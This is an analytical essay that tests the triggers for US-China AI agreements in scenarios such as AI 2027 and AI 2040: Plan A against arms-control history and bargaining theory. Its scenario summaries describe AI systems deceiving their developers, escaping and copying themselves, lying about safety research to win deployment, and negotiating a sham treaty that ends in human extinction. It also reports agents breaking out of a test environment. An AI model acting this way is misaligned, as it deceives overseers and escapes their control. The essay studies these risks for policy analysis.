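# What brings rival powers to negotiate over AI: the triggers in published scenarios, tested against diplomatic history

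## AI scenarios and arms agreements: the background

An AI scenario is a story, with dates, about how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how governments, companies and the public might respond. In some of the best-known scenarios, the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, agree to slow down or jointly control the technology they had been racing to build. No such agreement is in sight when the story opens, so the writer has to give a reason for the change: a leak from a laboratory, an AI system caught deceiving its makers, an angry public, a government that sees it is losing, or a crisis that nearly ends in war. Rival states have faced roughly similar events before, mostly in the nuclear age, and they signed arms agreements after some of these events but not others. Readers can use that record to judge how believable the change in each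 scenario is.

### Prediction, recommendation and exercise

*AI 2027* made the genre famous. It was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo calls it a scenario forecast. It is a scenario because it describes one concrete future in detail, and a forecast because each step was, as he told Lawfare in August 2026, the team's best guess at what would most likely follow the previous one.

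*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, after which its writers threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". They wrote the first of the scenario's two endings with no particular destination in mind, but added the second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Even a work of prediction can therefore contain a part written to reach a chosen ending, and the reasons the characters change course in that part deserve the closest scrutiny.

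In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a different type of scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a course of action. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) from 2030 until 2040. Kokotajlo writes policy advice as a story because, he argues, many plans look fine as a list of principles but turn out not to work once somebody works through, year by year, what carrying them out would involve. He calls this test scenario scrutiny.

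Plan A mixes recommendation and prediction more than its label suggests. Kokotajlo said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that everything in it except the key recommendations is a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, divides the two by country, with America wise "by narrative fiat" and its rivals required to behave believably. China's consent in Plan A is therefore a forecast and can be tested like any other.

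*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a planning exercise and belongs to neither type. It presents five scenarios with two endings each, which officials can use to test whether a policy holds up in very different worlds. The think tank considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. Its team began with 25 factors, cut them to nine, and treated each as either on or off, which gives 512 combinations. The team then discarded the inconsistent, implausible and irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

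One of the nine switches is an international AI safety agreement. At this stage of the method, the team could include an agreement without giving a cause. It did class public backlash as one of the "upstream" drivers that make an agreement more likely, and it set a very high threshold for backlash: more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut AI progress down completely. Once the team began writing the futures out year by year, it needed events as well. In the scenario called "Diplomacy", a major AI incident sets off a slowdown in training.

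These differences affect how a historical objection applies. If it turned out that mass protest had never produced a binding arms limit, a prediction that relied on protest would become less probable. A recommendation that relied on it could still be good advice, but its readers would have to find another way to achieve what it proposes. A planning exercise would be only somewhat less useful to officials.

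### What the race is for, and what an inspector could count

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, though the leading companies say openly that they are trying. Kokotajlo's definition in the Lawfare interview adds that such systems would be faster and cheaper than the people they outdo. In his scenarios, superintelligence arrives after AI systems learn to do the work of AI researchers and speed up the development of their successors, which speed it up again. This is why a small lead causes so much worry. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at something like six months, which would matter little in most industries but might matter a great deal if AI research began to accelerate in this way. The side ahead in such a race is the leader, and the side behind is the laggard. At parity, neither side expects to win outright.

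Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It is hard to rule out because developers train a modern system rather than write its behaviour line by line. *AI 2027* explains that a company can train a system to follow a written set of rules and principles, but cannot then look inside the system to confirm that the training worked. A system that behaves honestly in tests may be honest, or it may only have learned what the tests can detect. Scenario writers often have misalignment come to light through a warning shot, a visible and limited harm or near miss that reveals a larger danger. A possible real example occurred in July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

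An arms agreement needs something that can be counted, and in AI the best candidate is computing power, or compute. Unlike ideas and algorithms, compute requires a lot of physical equipment. Training an advanced system takes so many calculations (*AI 2027* estimates about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4) that large numbers of specialised chips have to run together. Few companies can design these chips, and few factories can make them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that around 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which are difficult to hide.

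Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using sales records for those outside the giant sites. Even if that figure is right, that coverage will not stay sufficient, because chips and algorithms improve every year and a given level of capability takes less and less hardware. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a deal between parties that distrust each other becomes impossible once a university-sized machine can train a dangerous system.

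Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. Kokotajlo argues that it is necessary because the two governments do not trust each other, and each might cheat if it could do so undetected. In Plan A, they first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate all the existing ones, and then move both new and existing chips into data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect.

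A cruder version needs no new technology. Inspectors could visit the data centres and touch the chips to check that they are cold, and therefore switched off. But the owners would earn nothing from the chips while they were off. Kokotajlo thinks a crash programme would need six to eighteen months to install monitoring that allowed useful work to continue, which is a long time for two rivals to leave their most valuable machines idle.

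### What counts as a deal

Scenario writers use the word "deal" for very different things. In the AI Futures Project's summary of the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the United States promises a misaligned Chinese superintelligence resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Arms negotiators have no experience of such a deal. The scenario Plan A is more familiar, and Planned Obsolescence's commentary on it, *total research transparency would be nice*, describes it as an arms control deal "at the most basic level". Arms control agreements vary widely, so it helps to sort them by how much they require of the parties.

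Talks are the least demanding grade. American and Chinese officials held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest and identifies the most significant as a joint position, taken by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. That went further than agreeing to meet again, but it was a declaration about something neither government was known to be racing towards, and it required little of either.

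The next category is risk-management measures, which make an accident or a misunderstanding less likely to end in war. The standard example is the 1963 hotline, a direct line between Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Another is the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Both measures were useful, but neither removed any weapons or stopped either side from building more.

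The most demanding grade of agreement is a binding limit on what the two sides are racing to acquire. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union capped for five years the number of launchers each could have for long-range ballistic missiles on land and at sea. These launchers were silos and submarine missile tubes, which were large enough for satellites to help count.

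Most AI treaty proposals are for agreements of this grade. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want Washington and Beijing to head a group of countries that caps how large AI training runs may be. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties don't trust each other. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine switches is also a binding agreement, in which at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, restrict the development of AI models above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability.

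Binding limits also tend to end. Astral Codex Ten cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons for several decades before the arrangement broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. It also cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which it says barely lasted two years.

A crisis that led two rival powers to set up a hotline is evidence that crises can produce hotlines. Whether the same crisis could have produced a limit on missiles, or could produce a ten-year delay in the most valuable technology either country has, is a separate question. A scenario writer who cites the hotline in support of a pause is therefore relying on evidence about a different kind of agreement.

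### Triggers and preconditions

A trigger, which some writers call a catalyst, is an event or change that leads rival governments to start negotiating. In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, and the deal starts in 2029. That gives two governments that begin as competitors about three years to reach the most demanding grade of agreement, with inspectors in each other's data centres. Ordinary diplomacy rarely moves that fast, so a scenario of this kind can hardly do without a trigger.

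Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the plot before the deal with China. He said he would now have the United States regulate its own companies first, because Beijing would be more likely to take an offer seriously if the US government had already made sacrifices at home.

The turn has drawn sharper criticism from outside. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change its policy would need, and so does not really test the policy. He notes that Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. (The figure in 80,000 Hours' summary is 5 to 20 percent, for Plan A or something like it.) Low odds do not refute a recommendation, since good advice often goes untaken. But Friedman's objection to the assumed political change seems right,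 because Kokotajlo offers Plan A as a plan that survives being worked through in detail, and the moment when two rivals agree to stop racing is one of those details.

Kokotajlo uses an example from 1941 to show how fast the unthinkable can become policy. He told 80,000 Hours that an American alliance with the Soviet Union was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, when it suddenly became possible. The example clearly illustrates a trigger, but it is a weaker precedent for arms agreements because the invasion produced a wartime alliance against a common enemy, which put no limit on either partner's weapons.

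A precondition is a standing circumstance without which a trigger produces no deal. In an example from Kokotajlo, both governments have had a fright and sincerely want to stop, but smugglers have brought so many chips into China that Beijing does not know where they all are. Beijing therefore cannot prove that no secret project is running on them, Washington assumes the worst, and the deal fails. The deal needs a list of the chips, which another fright would not provide, though even a perfect list would not by itself lead the governments to negotiate.

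Historical cases need the same care. When a crisis led to no agreement, it may have been too weak to push either side to negotiate, or it may have come when neither side could count the other's missiles.

A trigger can also fail because the agreement comes too late. The lag is the time between a trigger and the signing of the agreement that people credit to it, and in a race that ends on a particular date, a long lag is as bad as no agreement. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games on AI. Players representing the United States and China have agreed on a global shutdown in many of them, though not most, and usually too late, after a superintelligent system had already gone rogue. If anything, the games probably overstate how fast governments would agree, since players can settle in an afternoon what ministries argue over for years.

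There is a case against relying too heavily on history. Kokotajlo argues that a nuclear arsenal was never very dangerous to the country that owned it, whereas an AI system might turn on its owners, which would give even the leading country a reason to stop that no nuclear power ever had. He may be right, and a trigger without a precedent may still work, but a writer who relies on one should know that it has none. A trigger is a narrative convenience if it has an effect in a story that the diplomatic record does not show it having. Identifying such triggers means checking whether anything like each one has brought rival powers to an agreement before, and what grade of agreement it was.

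## What a trigger has to change before rivals will sign

Rival governments usually fail to agree on terms that both would prefer to an arms race, even though racing costs both sides money and exposes both to danger. Political scientists have several explanations for why rational governments fail in this way, and each points to something a trigger would have to change.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when they could agree on the likely result beforehand and avoid the losses of war. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can instead start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that.

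The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to fighting or, in an arms race, to continued racing. In Fearon's general version, state A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs the two states cA and cB, measured as shares of what they are disputing. The range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Higher costs widen the range, while a change in p shifts it without changing its width, so that the stronger state gets more. This result needs only mild assumptions: leaders do not seek risk, and they can divide the thing in dispute or make up the difference with payments.

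Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a bargain. One is that each side has private information about its own strength, which it has reason to exaggerate or hide. If both states in the example felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a claim without proof and might have used any proof against Japan.

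The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when both sides have all the relevant information. No higher authority can make states keep their promises, so a state has little reason to rely on a rival's promise if the rival will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

Arms races pose a harder version of the same puzzle because war is rare, while states arm nearly everywhere and all the time, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

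### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that two states are racing to build superintelligence. Winning is worth 100 to a state and losing is worth −100. Its chance of winning is p. There is also a chance, r, that the race ends in a catastrophe worth −1000 to both, such as a system that nobody can control. Racing costs each side 10. For either state, racing is then worth:

(1 − r)(100p − 100(1 − p)) − 1000r − 10

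An even deal, in which both rivals stop and neither gains on the other, is worth 0, minus 5 for the nuisance and risk of inspection. These figures are made up, and only how they change in relation to each other matters.

If governments do not believe in the catastrophe (r = 0), a leader with p = 0.8 values racing at 50 and refuses the deal. The laggard, with p = 0.2, values racing at −70 and would sign at once, but it cannot make a deal alone. At parity, both sides value racing at −10 and prefer the deal at −5. The two sides must be very closely matched, because with these numbers a leader prefers an even deal to racing only when its chance of winning is below 52.5 percent.

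If the leader is back at p = 0.8 but starts to worry, racing is worth 50 − 1060r to it, which drops below −5 once r exceeds about 5.2 percent. The leader still expects to beat its rival four times out of five, and has changed only its view of what winning would bring.

A payment can satisfy a confident leader that has no such worry. With r = 0 and p = 0.8, the leader needs at least 55 to bring the deal up to what it expects from racing, and the laggard would pay up to 65 to escape a race it expects to lose, so any sum between the two suits both. Fearon mentions the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia as examples of such bargains. The laggard could also offer concessions on another dispute instead of money.

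But the leader has to believe the laggard will pay. Say the laggard promises 60 in instalments, the leader stops, and the laggard catches up over the next few years. At parity, the former laggard would pay at most 5 to avoid a new race, so it has every reason to stop paying the rest. A leader that foresees this will keep racing. Paying in advance reverses the problem, since the leader could take the 60 and carry on. If the freeze preserved the lead, the leader could threaten to resume the race, which would make the laggard's promise easier to believe. But preserving the lead means policing the laggard's research as well as its chips.

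Fearon's historical parallel is Russia before 1914. Germany and Austria feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint there to avoid being attacked while it was weak. But the promise was so clearly unenforceable that nobody would have bothered to propose it. According to Powell (2006), large and rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure. AI systems that speed up AI research could cause such shifts, which would make it harder for rivals to reach an agreement.

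Fearon does see a partial remedy. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and in classical European diplomacy states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

### The price of being inspected

At parity, if each side lost more than 10 points by being inspected, instead of 5, both would go back to racing. Coe and Vaynman think this loss is the main reason arms control is so rare.

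Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can prevent an arms deal because they reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Monitoring has to reassure the watching state without revealing so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and for some weapons no level of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman reject the common explanation that fear of secret cheating prevents deals. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, it could always prove its compliance by letting the other side look, and a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. Their main model has one state that arms and another that watches, but an appendix shows that the main results hold when both can arm.

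States can avoid the problem if they can watch each other from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. They reached no limits on armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks were (one minister called it the "bareness of the cupboard") and that France would then stop trusting its guarantees.

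The same fear had far worse consequences for Iraq. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him and could have used what the inspectors saw. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

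The trade-off can also ease. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them at home. In the second round it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one, and the two sides signed. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the milder trade-off. But they also report that the Soviet leadership had decided its generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than protecting secrets. It is therefore hard to tell whether better inspections made the deal possible or wanting a deal made inspections seem less threatening.

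*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this reasoning to superintelligence and reaches a hopeful conclusion. It draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of technologies with both civilian and military uses. That study finds that control is most likely to work when inspectors can tell the military use from the civilian one and the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous, visible data centres that a state could keep separate from its military's computers.

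The weak point is that such a project is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. The companies openly trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so an inspector checking for the forbidden project would have to enter a rival's most valuable commercial sites. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many locations.

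### When governments start looking

A bargaining range can exist for years without anybody looking for it. In *Ripeness*, a study of how negotiations begin, Zartman (2000) argues that parties take up proposals, often long-standing ones, when they find themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate", where neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. They also need to see a way out, meaning that a negotiated solution seems possible and the other side seems willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps by showing that things could suddenly get much worse, but Zartman does not consider it essential.

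Whether a conflict is ripe for negotiation depends on what the parties perceive. In South Africa, the negotiations of 1990 to 1994 began because both sides saw a disaster coming, before casualties had reached that level. In Angola, the American mediator Chester Crocker waited years for the right moment. He dated the turning point to the second half of 1987, when South African and Cuban forces were escalating towards what proved to be a draw. Governments can also fail to notice a stalemate that is obvious to outsiders, and then the conflict is not ripe.

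In the illustration, parity corresponds to a hurting stalemate. The leader with p = 0.8 still expects to win, so it is not in one, however much the laggard suffers.

In Zartman's theory, ripeness is necessary for serious negotiations but guarantees neither that they will start nor that they will succeed. Zartman (2007) acknowledges three other limits in *Ripeness revisited*. The theory explains only why talks open. It makes early prevention look unpromising, because the pain that pushes parties to negotiate comes late. Agreements that rest on pain alone also tend to collapse as soon as one side thinks it can break the deadlock, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975.

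Most of Zartman's cases are wars, in which people are dying. An AI race may hurt the rivals much less, especially while the companies running it are growing. Zartman warns that a stalemate both sides can live with creates no pressure to settle.

### What each kind of trigger moves

The triggers in published scenarios affect different parts of the calculation. For the leader with p = 0.8 and r = 0, the table shows each change that would, on its own, make it accept an even deal.

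| Trigger | What it moves | Change needed in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Leak or accident | Believed chance of catastrophe (r) | From 0 to above 5.2% |
| Fear of losing | Chance of winning (p) | From 80% to below 52.5% |
| Exhaustion | Cost of racing | From 10 to above 65 |
| Public backlash | Domestic cost to the leaders | More than 55 on top of the 10 |
| Near-war crisis | Perceived risk of war | From 0 to above 5.2%, if war is as bad as the catastrophe |

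The thresholds for catastrophe and war are this low only because the illustration assumes that either would be ten times as bad as losing. A government that thought defeat nearly as bad as extinction would have a much higher threshold for signing.

A frightening event also has to concern a danger that the deal would remove. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it will go ahead despite its fear. An accident would change its choice only if the deal offered a believable way to stop China too.

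A confrontation over an island may convince both governments that war is close. But if stopping the AI race would leave the dispute over the island unchanged, the crisis gives them a reason to install a hotline but little reason to shut down data centres.

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. The illustration can be either game, depending on r. A state that cheated undetected while its rival kept the deal would be sure to win the race, and with r = 0 it would gain 90 by cheating. It would continue to gain from cheating until r reached about 8.2 percent. Between 5.2 and 8.2 percent, the leader would sign the deal and then break it if it could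 do so unseen. A moderate scare may therefore be enough to get a deal signed, but that deal may need more inspection than one signed after a severe scare.

Katzke and Futerman believe that a deal could last even if verification were far from perfect. This follows from the payoffs they choose, which give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A government that thought catastrophe unlikely would choose very different payoffs.

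The side that is ahead has to fear losing, but both sides can be overconfident at the same time. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each values racing at 30, and no payment from one to the other can make a deal acceptable to both. Actual parity would not help until both governments recognized it. Exhaustion and backlash also have to affect the leader. A laggard that runs out of money or faces public protests becomes keener on a deal it already wanted, and its difficulties may persuade the leader that victory is near.

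Some causes do not fit neatly into any row. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to its New Books Network page, that uncertainty after a change of leaders or social unrest can itself make arms control possible. A new government may judge the odds differently, have different priorities, or be harder for its rival to predict.

### Four tests, and the cases that came to nothing

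Each kind of trigger has a historical record, and the same four questions apply to every case in it.

1. **Did the trigger come before the talks?** An event that happens after negotiators have sat down may speed up a deal or sink it, but it cannot explain why they sat down.
2. **Did it move both sides?** Both governments must end up preferring a deal. Evidence that the side ahead changed its mind is worth the most, because the side behind often needed no persuading.
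3. **Would the deal have come anyway?** Proposals may have been waiting for years, and something else, such as a new way to verify compliance, may have removed the real obstacle.
4. **Which grade of agreement resulted?** A trigger that has led to talks or a hotline may never have led to a binding limit.

These questions are of little use if they are asked only about successes. Rival powers have scares, protests and budget troubles all the time, so anyone who looks back from a signed treaty will find one shortly before it, but similar events may also have preceded many years without an agreement. Zartman guards against this in his theory by insisting that researchers identify a ripe moment from independent signs, such as leaders' statements that they can neither win nor bear the losses, and never from the fact that negotiations followed.

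A better method is to compare failures with similar successes. Coe and Vaynman compare the American proposal of 1964 to freeze strategic weapons, which failed, with the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which dealt with similar limits and succeeded. Someone studying SALT I alone could attribute its success to almost any event of the intervening years. The comparison focuses attention on what had changed between the two attempts. Coe and Vaynman argue that the decisive change was satellite surveillance, a precondition missing in 1964, which let each side check the limits without entering the other's territory.

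Cases in which no talks began are the hardest to count because they leave no negotiating record. During the Cold War, several false alarms caused by technical faults or human error made a nuclear attack seem imminent. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds it far from obvious that they made governments much more open to arms control. A scenario writer who has an accident lead two powers to negotiate must account for those alarms as well as the crises that were followed by treaties.

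## How published scenarios get from a race to a deal

Some scares in *AI 2027* neither stop the race nor lead to negotiations. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In January 2027, the safety team at OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, finds that its newest system, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection if it escaped.

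China, meanwhile, is losing the race. The AI Futures Project gives it about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and puts its best company about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader starts merging the country's AI research into a single national effort and sends over 80 percent of new chips to a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the Western advantage in chips, and the intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the files that make up a trained system. Being behind might give Beijing a reason to want a truce, but it isn't seeking one at this point in the story.

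### A leak, and a treaty nine months later

The scare that prompts action comes in October 2027, when an insider leaks evidence to the *New York Times* that Agent-4, a later OpenBrain system, is misaligned. The public is outraged. European leaders demand a pause, and China joins them. The White House puts officials on a committee that oversees OpenBrain, and the scenario's ending depends on whether the committee votes to let the company keep using Agent-4.

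In the more hopeful ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning its researchers can follow. It stays ahead of China because the government gives it most of the computing power of its American competitors. By the summer of 2028 the United States has a superintelligence that it controls, while China has a weaker one that is misaligned. The two countries reach a deal in July. Officials on both sides negotiate with help from AI advisers, and the Chinese system bargains with the Americans on its own behalf.

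The leak explains the slowdown at OpenBrain much better than it explains the treaty. The outcry, the committee and the vote are all American. China does call for a pause, but a country that is behind would want the leader to stop anyway, so this is weak evidence that the leak changes anyone's mind in Beijing. The United States signs only after it has rebuilt its lead with safer systems and can negotiate from strength. By then, China's AI is also willing to betray its own government. Under those two conditions, the treaty might well have followed even without the leak.

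In *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this ending to a Hail Mary pass, the long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game. He thinks it shows that things could in theory turn out well but offers no strategy for getting there.

### A treaty that AIs negotiate

In the other ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. Within about two months, Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's aims rather than the company's. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *AI-2027 scenario* (2025), the misaligned systems lie about AI safety research and convince policymakers that national security requires their deployment. The race with China makes it politically impossible to shut them down.

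By late 2028 both countries are rapidly building up AI-designed weapons and robot factories. In 2029 their AIs negotiate a treaty to end the arms race. Both governments agree to replace their own systems with one that the AIs design together, because they believe it will enforce the treaty impartially. The new system instead serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it wipes out humanity.

A year or less is quick for an arms treaty, but these negotiators do not represent the governments they speak for. They also appear to have solved the commitment problem. Each government accepts a jointly designed system because it looks like an authority that could enforce the treaty.

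Diplomatic history contains no talks between AIs, so only the human half of the story can be tested against it. In that half, an alarming military build-up makes two governments ready to accept a treaty that somebody else has prepared.

### An election about AI

Early in Plan A, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, and some smaller reforms also go through. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that these measures matter but don't change the race. AI systems then keep making alarming jumps in capability, which Astral Codex Ten calls "Mythos moments" after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised concerns about cybersecurity in 2026. After several of these jumps, American officials believe the situation is slipping out of control. Analysts still insist that if America slowed down alone, China would continue and gain a dangerous advantage.

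Kokotajlo expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election because of the industry's size. He thinks that even if current growth slows, AI companies could by then be the largest in the world and could be spending more on data centres than the United States spends on its armed forces.

The candidates argue over five plans:

- **Plan D** is the default, to race as fast as possible.
- **Plan C** slows American companies by a few months, but not by enough to lose the lead over China.
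- **Plan B** does the same and also slows China against its will, by strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A** is a deal with China for a slow and transparent advance, which Axios reports as a "verified slowdown".
- **Plan S** is a deal with China to shut AI development down.

The scenario does not name the winner of the presidential election, but the winner carries out the plan they campaigned on, which in this scenario is Plan A. In 2029 the president proposes a joint regime to China, and China agrees.

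In Plan A, human officials do the negotiating throughout. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he imagines hundreds of people in each government calling each other constantly, much as American and Soviet staffs coordinated during the Second World War, rather than one conference followed by a signature. Washington and Beijing consult other countries from the start, and within a year or two most major countries have joined what the scenario calls the Consortium. The result is a binding limit on the thing both sides were racing for, so Plan A depends on its trigger to achieve more than almost any diplomat has expected of one.

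How long the deal takes depends on which event counts as the trigger. It takes under fourteen months if measured from the November 2028 election to the end of 2029, and about three years if measured from Mythos, with further scares along the way. If the scares were enough to produce a deal, it is odd that they did not do so sooner. A more charitable reading is that they changed what voters wanted, and the election then let voters act on it. But this would make the trigger an American election, and China holds no such elections.

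Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's own writers, expects faster progress than its dates assume. The 2030 date for superintelligence without a deal is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, and a president elected that November takes office in January 2029. If he is right, negotiations would begin after AI systems had already begun improving themselves at full speed.

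Kokotajlo now prefers a version in which American regulation comes first, and he has sketched one possible rule for it. The leading companies would have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He tentatively guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The rule would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. Washington would then watch what Beijing did and press for a deal if China raced ahead.

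In this version, a much weaker trigger is enough, because Americans who already want regulation can have it without another country's consent. But the deal with China becomes a separate step that needs its own trigger, and if the American rule does slow China down, Washington will feel less urgency about that deal.

### Incidents, and a race that dies down

The Centre for Future Generations' "Diplomacy" scenario relies on an AI incident, and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* relies on a fatal incident at a hospital together with job losses. In both, anyone can see the harm. The danger needs no explanation after a death in a hospital, whereas readers of the leaked memo in *AI 2027* have to understand why a system that behaves well in tests might still be dangerous.

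But visible harm may lead to a narrow remedy. After a hospital death, a government could ban the AI system that caused it, or ban AI from hospitals, without addressing the race for superintelligence. It can likewise respond to job losses with taxes, benefits and limits on automation without speaking to its rival. An incident is more likely to lead to talks between rivals if it harms people in several countries, or if it is caused by the kind of system that both sides are competing to build.

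"The Plateau", another scenario from the same think tank, has no deal because there is no longer a reason to race. Models improve through 2026 but still make basic reasoning mistakes, and a shortage of training data holds them back. American investment stalls. By 2027 the most useful systems are small, cheap models that run on local machines and suit particular languages and communities. One of the two endings, "A Bright Winter", is a slower, more decentralised period in which trust and access grow.

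Disappointment is the closest thing to a trigger here, and investors feel it before any government does. It might also make a later agreement harder, because inspectors could not track capable models on millions of ordinary computers.

### Win first, or threaten first

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reverses the usual order by proposing that the United States and its allies offer China a deal only after they have built a decisive lead. In his plan, Beijing would see that it could not win and would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs.

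The trigger in this plan affects only China, since the United States wants a deal on its own terms from the beginning. The plan's weak point is the promise, because a country with a decisive lead in superintelligence could break it at any time. China could also try something else before the lead became decisive. In *AI 2027*, its agencies use that period to plan a theft.

In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, Anthropic makes a similar case for staying ahead. It argues that the United States must remain in front because systems that transform the balance of power could arrive by 2028, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026). The paper appeared in May 2026, while President Trump was visiting China.

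In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state can sabotage a rival's AI project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres, and that this threat gives every major power reason not to seek sole control of superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the model of mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The resulting standoff requires no signed agreement, though the two sides would need to talk enough to avoid misreading each other.

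This is attractive because it works on both governments at once, and neither has to believe that AI might escape human control. Each only has to fear the other's superintelligence, and it is easier to persuade a defence ministry of that danger. Friedman objects to a related proposal in Plan A, to leave new data centres easy to destroy, and the objection seems to apply here too. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because enough weapons survive a first strike for the country attacked to retaliate. Data centres would not survive, so their vulnerability could tempt a government to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

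### The plots side by side

The table lists the plots and proposals that specify a route to a settlement. The lag is the time from the trigger to the signature.

| Scenario or proposal | Trigger | Government it moves | Who makes the deal | Lag | Grade of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Leak, public outcry, oversight vote | United States | Officials, with AIs bargaining alongside them | 9 months | Binding limit |
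| *AI 2027*, race ending | Military build-up | Both | AIs | About a year | Binding limit, but a sham |
| Plan A | Capability scares and an election in America; in China, similar fears and the prospect of losing | Both, for partly different reasons | Officials | Under 14 months from the election, about 3 years from Mythos | Binding limit |
| *Situational Awareness* | A decisive American lead | China | Officials | Deal follows the lead | Limits mainly on China |
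| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threat of sabotage | Both | Nobody has to sign | None | Deterrence, with some risk management |

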